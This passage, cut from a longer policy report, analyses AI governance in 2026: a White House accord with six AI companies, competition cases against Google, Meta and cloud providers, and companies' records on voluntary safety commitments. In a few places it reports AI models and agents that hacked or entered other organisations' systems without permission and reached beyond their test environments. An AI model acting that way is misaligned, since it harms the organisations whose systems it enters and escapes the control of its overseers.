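| Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | The company's internal team and its external auditor |
| Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 | A committee of the company's board |
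| Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work | A committee of the company's board |
| Have an independent board committee oversee all of this | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | — |
| Meet the other companies regularly to agree standards and best practices | — | — |

Only their word binds the six companies to the accord, which sets no penalty for breaking any of its promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

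The most demanding promise is that models will not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. A company can keep most of the others by setting up a team or a committee, but this one requires a result, and another unauthorised intrusion would be fairly clear evidence that the company had broken it. Outsiders could sometimes detect an intrusion too, because the victim may notice. The companies had good reason to include this promise, since Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

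The auditing arrangements resemble those of a large bank, where one team manages risks, another checks the first team's work, and the board receives reports from both. But a bank also has a public supervisor that can examine its records and fine it, and the accord gives no government agency that role. The company chooses and pays its auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that Laux and colleagues identified in European AI law. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and the four layers don't include publishing them.

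A board committee may also struggle to restrain the person who runs the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he could remove the directors on an independent committee if they insisted on delaying a model.

The December dates make the accord easier to check, because by early January anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and published a roadmap. The board meeting deadline is less firm, because the companies agreed only to "aim" for it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards are also "internal", so a company could set itself easy ones.

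### Self-policing as national policy

Critics object more to the accord's place in American policy than to any single promise. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that the accord "formalizes industry self-regulation" as the US government's response to a run of alarming safety failures. Trump would probably not dispute this, since he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution.

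On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. On that account, self-policing failed because nobody would overrule the executives, even though staff had seen the danger. The internal team that the accord requires would help only if the board committee was willing to back it against management.

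The main defence of the accord is that it was quick and that the right companies signed it. Trump got six signatures less than three months after the Hugging Face attack. The companies took about nine more weeks to accept deadlines, but most summit declarations have none. The UN's first negotiated list of priorities for AI governance is due in May 2027 at the earliest. Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call in November, both signed in Washington.

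A quick agreement is valuable if the companies keep it, and their record on similar promises to the White House in 2023 is probably the best guide to whether they will. But working quickly also meant settling for a one-page text, which left the companies to decide what counts as an adequate control, how much access the auditor gets and when a problem is serious enough to stop work. A slower negotiation might have settled some of these questions, or some companies might not have signed.

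Supporters of the accord disagree about what should come next. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu reports that he treated the job as done. The text is consistent with both views, because the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" but don't say when, or what would make it necessary.

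The task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could influence that decision. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control of models and accountability for them.

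The 120 days end around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. By then, the task force can see which companies have hired auditors and set standards. It is unlikely to know much about whether the controls work, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If it wanted better evidence, it could ask the companies to set one and share the audit results with the government.

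### What partner countries get

The administration offers other countries American technology instead of a share in making global rules. In New Delhi, Kratsios urged governments to build "sovereign" AI, by which he meant systems that they own and control but assemble largely from the best foreign components. He announced a programme to connect their companies with American suppliers, AI financing through several US agencies and a new World Bank fund, and a Tech Prosperity Corps, which would send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps. These measures respond to developing countries' demands at the UN for help building capacity, though Kratsios gave no sums.

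CSIS notes that a July 2025 US executive order on AI exports is meant to spread American standards and governance models worldwide, as well as American products. The administration is therefore less opposed to common rules than its speeches suggest. It wants countries to adopt them by choosing American systems rather than by negotiating them through the UN. A small country might get useful technology sooner by accepting the American offer, but it would have less say in the standards that come with it.

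Pax Silica, an initiative that the State Department launched in December 2025, has governments cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It has 24 signatories, and nine governments reached a further supply-chain accord in November 2026. This cooperation can protect a country from a supplier that might cut it off for political reasons, and it gives governments a more concrete benefit than a declaration of principles does. But a secure supply of chips doesn't make the models that run on them safer. The large American companies are also the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so they are likely to gain a good deal from a steadier supply.

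The Commerce Department's 18-day suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 gave partner countries a reason to doubt their access to American technology. In February Kratsios had told foreign governments that American companies could build AI infrastructure for them, adding, "They build it; it's yours." That may be true of a data centre, but a proprietary model stays under its developer's control and therefore within reach of the developer's government.

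Suppose two hospitals in a partner country both use American chips in buildings their government owns. One sends its patients' scans over the internet to an American company's model. The other runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines. If Washington orders the company to switch its model off, the first hospital loses the service that day, while the second can carry on. The first could keep a backup system ready, but it would have to pay for the backup and test it on its own patients.

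The suspension also weakens the claim that keeping governance national avoids centralised control. For 18 days, one national government department decided whether people anywhere in the world could use the two models. There may have been good safety reasons for the decision, and supporters of binding rules want a regulator that can act this fast. But foreign users could not vote out the officials responsible, which is the administration's complaint about international bodies.

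An ally that wanted to keep buying American models could reasonably ask for advance notice of a suspension, an explanation and a way to appeal. The accord's promises, made three months later, include none of these. Without them, a foreign government's obvious safeguard against a suspension is an open-weight model, probably a Chinese one.

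## The case for tackling market power through competition law

Suspending an AI model does less damage if its users can move quickly to another supplier. Many can't, and some researchers, campaigners and former officials see this as a main reason why AI is hard to trust. They include the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York; the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies in the United States and Europe; and Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025. They argue that a company whose customers cannot leave loses little by releasing a carelessly made product, and that a company that governments depend on has little to fear from regulators. Competition law could weaken both kinds of dependence. Unlike a treaty on AI, it already exists, binds companies and allows for large fines.

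But competition law does not require companies to test their models or report incidents. It can make AI safer only indirectly, by giving customers, rivals and employees alternatives to the dominant companies.

### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Leading companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Well over half of AI chips; 80% or more if the count leaves out chips that cloud companies design for themselves |
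| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 28%, 21% and 14% of the world market |
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 40%, 27% and 21% of business spending on access to models, late 2025 |
| Distribution | Google | 90% of general web searches |

The cloud figures, from *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026), are the most reliable of the four. Estimates for chips vary with what the analyst counts. The figures for models are an estimate by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and are a year old in a market that changes quickly. Google's share of search is a poor measure of how many people use its AI, but it does indicate how many Google can reach without asking them to install anything.

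The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China 15% and all other countries 10%. These figures support the developing countries' complaint about access, but they measure concentration by country. A competition authority would need to know which companies own the machines and whether their customers have alternatives.

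Market shares alone can understate the problem. A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of all the companies' shares, and under the 2023 US merger guidelines a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The three big cloud companies contribute 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421 and the many smaller providers probably add little, so the world cloud market is only moderately concentrated by this measure. But a customer that has built its systems around one company's proprietary tools cannot easily use the other two, so it may in effect have only one supplier.

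### How concentration could make AI less trustworthy

AI developers need chips, cloud capacity and data, and they often have to buy them from a competitor, as Anthropic does from Google. That supplier could raise its customer's prices or serve its own laboratory first. Critics of concentration fear that a developer under this pressure would cut work that brings in no revenue, such as safety testing. Outside researchers may also need computing power and access from the same companies whose claims they want to check. Dependence on a few suppliers also spreads the effects of accidents. Kirkwood notes that a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 disrupted government services, healthcare, schools and policing. A hospital that ran diagnostic software on the affected servers could have lost access to it, however well the developer had tested the model.

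Large companies can also gain influence over a laboratory without buying it. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a laboratory, which agrees to spend $3 billion of it on the investor's servers. The investor gets most of its money back as sales, owns a stake, and gains a customer that would find it expensive to switch providers. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff examined partnerships of this kind between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to share in revenue, some consultation and control rights, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers. They did not decide whether anyone had broken the law, and the report did not require any company to change its contracts.

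These investments can blur accountability, because an investor may press a laboratory to release a model early without being answerable for what the model does. Merger law may not help, as a British case shows. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gone on to control it, so there was no merger to review. But neither laboratory could easily have paid for frontier training without a rich partner, so a ban on such deals might have left frontier development to Google and Meta.

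Bundling an AI product with a popular service gives it users from the start. Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp, and Google places AI-written summaries (AI Overviews) above its search results. Someone who wants a more accurate or more private assistant has to look for one. Because the bundled product gains users whether or not it is any good, the company has less reason to spend money on making it trustworthy. But bundling is also convenient, and many people would probably choose the built-in assistant anyway.

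Finally, a company can hire a rival's staff instead of buying the rival. In March 2024 Microsoft recruited most of the team at Inflection AI, a start-up with its own chatbot, including two of its founders, and paid the company for a licence to its technology. Inflection survived but stopped being much of a competitor. The CMA still treated the deal as a merger, because the team and its know-how amounted to a business, but cleared it. Deals like this can remove an independent laboratory that might have taken more care, and leave its users with a product that few engineers maintain.

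Regulators should be careful about restricting how AI companies hire from one another, because staff who can leave are also a check on their employer. A safety researcher who disagrees with management has more influence if a rival would quickly hire them. A sensible rule would cover deals that transfer a whole team and its technology, but not individual job moves.

There is little evidence that these four practices make AI less safe. Each explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that concentrated markets produce more AI accidents than competitive ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI faces strong competition from Anthropic and Google. The case on accountability is stronger, since a customer or government with no alternative has less power to make demands.

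### What courts and regulators have ordered

Most of the main cases are about access to markets, and several now cover AI directly.

| Subject | Authority | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | US FTC | Staff study published in January 2025, without orders |
| Google's search monopoly, including AI products | US federal court | Remedies in force for six years; appeals pending |
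| Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp | Italian competition authority | Temporary order, December 2025 |
| Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp | European Commission | Temporary order, June 2026; main investigation open |
| Publishers' content in Google's AI | European Commission | Investigation open since December 2025 |
| Access to Android and Google's search data | European Commission | Orders issued in July 2026 |
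| Google's preference for its own services in search | European Commission | €460 million fine, July 2026 |
| Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | European Commission | New duties apply from June 2027 |

In the American search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. Google had paid phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine, including an estimated $20 billion to Apple in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). Mehta set out remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December.

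AI was a large part of both the reasoning and the result. Mehta wrote that generative AI "plays a significant role in these remedies", as SBC News (2025) reported. Chatbots had become possible rivals to Google's search engine, which made Mehta more cautious about breaking the company up. They were also a market that Google might capture with the same methods. So the judgment covers Google's Gemini assistant and its other products built on large language models:

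- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, according to the US Justice Department.
- Default agreements can last no longer than one year.
- Google cannot make payments or access to one product depend on a partner's use of another, a rule that Winston & Strawn (2025), a law firm, singles out as one of the most notable. A phone maker that wanted Google's app store, for instance, would not have to install Gemini as well.
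- Google must share some search data with qualified competitors, which Tech Policy Press notes can include AI companies.

According to Digiday, a five-member technical committee with expertise in AI, economics and privacy monitors Google's compliance with the remedies and vets the competitors. The remedies are far more definite than any summit declaration because they bind a named company to specific conduct for six years, and a judge can enforce them. But the committee's job is to check whether Google treats its rivals fairly, which does not include assessing whether Gemini is safe.

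Both sides in the Google search case want the appeals court to change the result. In July 2026, federal enforcers asked it to stop Google sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case want it to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. They argue that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding. Its brief relies on the principle that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The parties asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority'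 For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing over how to carry out the existing order.

In September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined to order Google to sell its advertising exchange or its tool for publishers, although she had found that the company illegally monopolised those markets too. Vaheesan, of the Open Markets Institute, thinks the judges identified the wrongdoing and then left Google the means to repeat it. The Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* argues, by contrast, that remedies that help conventional search engines are beside the point, because companies are unlikely to build another one now that AI has changed the market.

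AI has given Google new rivals in search. But Google is also one of the leading AI developers and can put its assistant in front of almost everyone who uses the web, so new technology won't necessarily produce new market leaders. The one-year limit on default deals will be a useful test of whether the critics are right about the payments. They will have been right if Apple and Samsung keep choosing Google every year because it pays the most.

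### WhatsApp and the publishers

European authorities moved faster on Meta. In 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for business users, which kept rival AI assistants off the platform. Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its own assistant into the app, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. Meta later offered access for a fee. The European Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", and on 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access (Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

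The Commission's interim order can last until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission also required Meta to provide certain messages for free, as Meta had before the change.

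Temporary orders like this are unusual. The Commission normally finishes an investigation first, but by then the provider of a small assistant might have gone out of business. By acting early, the Commission risks being wrong about the law, and Meta said it would appeal. Meta also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free. That is a fair point about who benefits, but the order still gives WhatsApp users a choice they would otherwise lack.

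In December 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into Google's use of content for AI. Its *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* describes concerns that Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, and that it gives itself privileged access to their work, which would put rival AI developers at a disadvantage. A newspaper that refused to let Google summarise its articles might have to give up its place in ordinary search results, which it can hardly do without. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google's use of content for AI* explains that people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use them for purposes including AI training.

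In June 2026, Google announced an opt-out for publishers on the same day that the CMA ordered it to provide one in Britain. According to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), the European Commission then asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out, and their answers could decide the case. Five French publishing groups still lodged a complaint at the end of October. Their public statement includes no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*), so outsiders cannot yet judge how much the summaries have harmed them.

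This case has the clearest connection with trustworthy AI. An AI summary is only as reliable as the reporting behind it, and if readers stop visiting the sites that pay for reporting, there will be less of it to summarise. An opt-out may not solve the problem, because if one newspaper withdraws and its competitors don't, Google can still use their articles, and the newspaper loses any visits the summary might have brought. Publishers might need to bargain together to get payment, which raises its own competition questions.

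### The Digital Markets Act reaches AI from the side

Ordinary competition cases take years because the authority has to prove that each practice is harmful. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, instead lets the Commission designate certain very large companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services and imposes a list of duties on them before any harm is proven. The law covers AI models through listed services such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing, because it has no separate category for them.

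On 16 July 2026 the Commission used the DMA to make Google open its Android operating system to rival AI services and share search data (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). Competing search engines and chatbots can get daily records for five years at cost-based prices. Google had wanted to leave out more than 90% of unique queries, but the Commission refused (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026).

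Unique queries are useful to a rival because they show what people want when they ask for something unusual, but they are also the most likely to identify someone. A search that combines a surname, a village and a rare illness could point to one patient even if the account has no name attached. Sharing these queries can therefore create a conflict between competition and trustworthiness, since nearly every list of what makes AI trustworthy includes privacy. The conflict is manageable if an independent tester checks whether the data can identify people before rivals receive the data, but the more a regulator removes, the less the data help competition.

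A week later the Commission fined Google for favouring its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services in search results (European Commission, *Case DMA.100193*, 2026). The €460 million fine was 0.13% of Alphabet's annual turnover (Rijo, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, 2026), or about eleven hours of revenue, for a breach that lasted 28 months. The maximum fine was roughly 77 times as large. The order to stop probably matters more to Google than the money. The finding did not cover AI Overviews.

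The Commission designated cloud services last. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it has at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or an average market value of at least €75 billion, and also has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. The cloud companies had not met these thresholds, partly because they sell mostly to other businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission can also designate a company after an investigation, as it did for Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure on 8 December 2026 (European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026)).

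Its investigators found that proprietary features made it hard for customers to leave, and that heavy investment in AI was strengthening this dependence. The two companies have six months to comply. They will have to let customers move data continuously to another provider, and will not be allowed to stop customers from switching between software services that run on their clouds. In principle, a bank could then keep its records with Amazon and buy its AI tools elsewhere.

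The Open Markets Institute's European branch welcomed the EU's decision to name Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers (*OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*). *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud. The Commission is unsure how well the law fits cloud services, since few of its articles were written with them in mind, and a third investigation into that question is still open. Continuous access to data also doesn't remove the cost of rewriting software that relies on one company's tools.

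### Why no world competition authority exists

These cases apply only within each authority's market, and no international body can investigate a global monopoly. The Commission can order an American company to change what it does in Europe, but WhatsApp users elsewhere get the same choice only if Meta extends it voluntarily or their own authority acts.

Governments have tried to create common competition rules twice. The Havana Charter of 1948 would have set up an International Trade Organization with a role in controlling restrictive business practices, but the US Congress never approved it. The World Trade Organization (WTO) began to study the subject in 1996. The EU wanted an agreement with binding core principles. Many developing countries feared it would be costly to run and would mainly help foreign multinationals enter their markets, and the United States doubted trade negotiators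 should write competition law. Talks broke down at the 2003 ministerial meeting in Cancún, and WTO members dropped competition from the negotiating round in 2004. Competition authorities now compare methods through the International Competition Network, a voluntary forum with no power over companies or governments.

The closest thing to a joint position on AI is a statement of 23 July 2024 by the heads of the FTC, the US Justice Department's antitrust division, the CMA and the European Commission's competition portfolio. They warned that a few companies could control the main inputs, that large digital companies could extend their power into AI, and that partnerships could let those large companies steer the market. They favoured fair dealing, products that work together, and choice for customers.

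The statement created no duty, deadline or joint investigation, and its signatories stressed that each authority would keep making its own decisions. Three of the four signatories, including Khan, had left office by early 2025. Even so, the statement anticipated later cases fairly well, and all four authorities could already act on its concerns under their own laws. That makes it more useful than a declaration by governments that would still have to pass legislation. China's competition authority did not take part, so the statement covers at most one side of frontier AI development.

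### Whether more competitors would mean more racing

Some of the people most worried about frontier AI think this programme could backfire. Suppose that each of a company's rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping a promise to finish its safety tests before release. With three rivals, the chance that all of them wait is 0.9³, or about 73%. With ten, it is about 35%. A company that fears being overtaken therefore has more reason to rush when it has more competitors. In the formal model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), adding teams can likewise raise the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

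A small number of companies is also easier to supervise. An agency with 60 inspectors could assign 20 to each of three laboratories but only two to each of 30. And three laboratories could more easily agree to slow down together, if competition law allowed it.

Defenders of competition law correctly reply that the industry is already concentrated and is racing anyway, so having only a few companies does not prevent a race. A true monopolist might feel less pressure, but few people would trust one private company with the technology, and that company might still race against a foreign rival. Supervision also depends on the government's power over a company, and extra inspectors are little help if the government relies on the company too heavily to suspend its licence. Whether safety rules themselves protect the largest companies is a separate dispute.

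Competition does not reliably reward care, either. Vaheesan supports stronger action against Google but accepts that "competition is not always good", citing Google's move, under pressure from investors, into advertising based on tracking users. England's National Health Service is better evidence of when competition helps. In the 1990s its hospitals competed partly on price, while buyers knew little about quality, and Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) found that more competition was associated with more deaths after heart attacks. After a reform in 2006, prices were fixed and patients could choose their hospital with better information. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) found that death rates then fell faster where hospitals faced more competition.

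The AI market now looks more like the hospital market of the 1990s, because customers can easily compare models on price and speed but have little way of knowing how well a developer contains its agents during testing. More competition could well reward price and speed at the expense of safety. Published audits and incident reports would make careful developers more likely to gain customers, and minimum safety rules would limit how far the others could cut corners.

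The danger also depends on the layer. Helping more companies train frontier models before anyone enforces such a minimum carries the risk critics describe. Letting a hospital change its cloud provider, or a WhatsApp user pick another assistant, adds much less to the race, because neither makes training a frontier model much cheaper. Most orders so far are of this second kind, although Google's search data could help a rival improve its models as well as its search results.

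## Do companies and governments keep voluntary promises?

Minimum safety rules would be less urgent if AI companies reliably kept the promises they already make. Supporters of voluntary accords, including the Trump administration, think public promises change what companies do, but supporters of binding law, such as Aguirre, doubt that companies will keep a promise once doing so means falling behind a rival.

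The leading companies have a fairly good record of publishing the documents they promised, but a worse record on promises to stop work when a model becomes too dangerous. For some promises, outsiders cannot tell what the companies have done.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues, but the administration assigned nobody to check whether the companies kept them.

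Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later did some of that checking from outside. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, two indicators covered the promise to encourage outsiders to report weaknesses: whether the company offered bounties, contests or prizes for such reports, and whether its existing bounty programme covered AI systems. A company got a point only if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

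Companies earned an average of 16 out of 30 points, or 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information with companies and governments | 53% |
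| Test models by trying to make them misbehave ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Help to solve society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% (17% in the abstract) |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them is the weakest area in Wang and colleagues' study, whether ten or 11 companies score zero. The two figures differ because Palantir gets full marks in the tables but zero in the abstract.

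The highest score, for marking AI-generated audio and images, is somewhat inflated. Several companies got full credit because they made no models that produce such content. The eight companies that did make them still averaged about 84%.

Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 had also made the 2023 promises. Together these five earned 71% of the available points, well above the average, but only a third of the points for protecting model weights.

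### What a public score can and cannot show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, so the low score for protecting model weights is hard to interpret.

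The low score for rewarding outsiders is harder to excuse, because a bounty only attracts reports if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero, including Salesforce, which pointed to its bounty programme but did not say that it covered AI systems.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had agreed to share non-public information with the government.

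The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies had a commercial reason to do so anyway. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for those that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. To measure the effect of the promises, they would have needed scores from before July 2023 and from similar companies that never signed.

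### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

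The deadline was the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. A month later, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, included frameworks from 12 companies. xAI's was a draft. The watchdog group The Midas Project found that xAI then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). xAI published a final version that August.

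As of December 2025, the other eight signatories had still not published a full framework for severe risks. METR listed six with no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

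Companies did worse on a stricter test by The Midas Project (2025), which found that ten of the original 16 had not publicly met every part of the commitment by the deadline. The highest grade was a B−, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F.

Still, the Seoul promise probably changed companies' conduct. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, with over half of the announcements made in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Some companies might have written a framework anyway, but the number that appeared around a fixed public deadline is good evidence in favour of accords.

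The documents vary more in content than one would expect from their number. The next table uses the counts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the last column shows each count as a share of all 20 companies that made the promise.

| What the company had published by December 2025 | Companies | Share of signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | 12 | 60% |
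| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | 45% |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |

Cohere, Naver and Nvidia published frameworks without capability thresholds. They did not necessarily break their promise, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as estimates of risk.

Most of the thresholds describe how much a model would help someone do serious harm, especially with biological weapons or cyberattacks. When METR compared them, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent covered models that could give a novice "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft ranked models from low to critical risk and said it preferred qualitative thresholds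 because they were more flexible.

Words like "significantly" leave companies a lot of room for interpretation. Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task without a model's help, and 20% succeed with it. One company could say the model crossed the threshold because it doubled the success rate, while another could say the help was not significant because 80% of novices still failed. Outsiders could not easily prove either company wrong, although the Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

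Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored low, though the researchers accept that this may be natural in such a young field. They also found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them, which is a more serious problem for supporters of accords.

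### Companies that loosened their own rules

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some had made their promises conditional on what competitors did. One of the index's reviewers said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

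Anthropic's case is the best known. The company published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by the summer of 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Early versions committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place, but in version 3.0, published in February 2026, it stopped promising to do so regardless of what its rivals did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

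OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These reasons have some merit. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, a less careful developer may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. But the same reasons also support the main argument for binding law, because if they are right, nobody can rely on a company's promise to stop while its rivals are free to continue.

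It is less clear whether the companies broke their word. The Seoul text allows their approaches to "evolve" if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic and OpenAI did. But the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot control, with no exception for what a rival does. A company that used the first provision to get around this promise would technically comply with the agreement but remove most of its value.

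Companies have also released models before publishing the safety documents that should accompany them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was "experimental", which may be a sensible distinction inside a laboratory, but the public could already use the model without a report to help them judge whether the release was safe.

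In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had not joined the White House commitments but had promised in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses. xAI published a report for Grok 4 in August.

### Reports to the OECD and grades from outside

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct depends on companies describing their own behaviour. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected their reports through a standard questionnaire. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* follows the code's 11 actions and covers how an organisation assesses risks, reports incidents and shares information.

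The first round produced 25 reports. They came from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Japan's Fujitsu and NTT, and from research and educational institutions, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* still counted 25 on 4 May 2026.

To make reporting easier, the OECD (2026) launched a shorter version of the questionnaire in May 2026, aimed partly at small and medium-sized companies and compatible with several other risk management systems. Organisations can submit reports at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their reports every year. It set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analysis.

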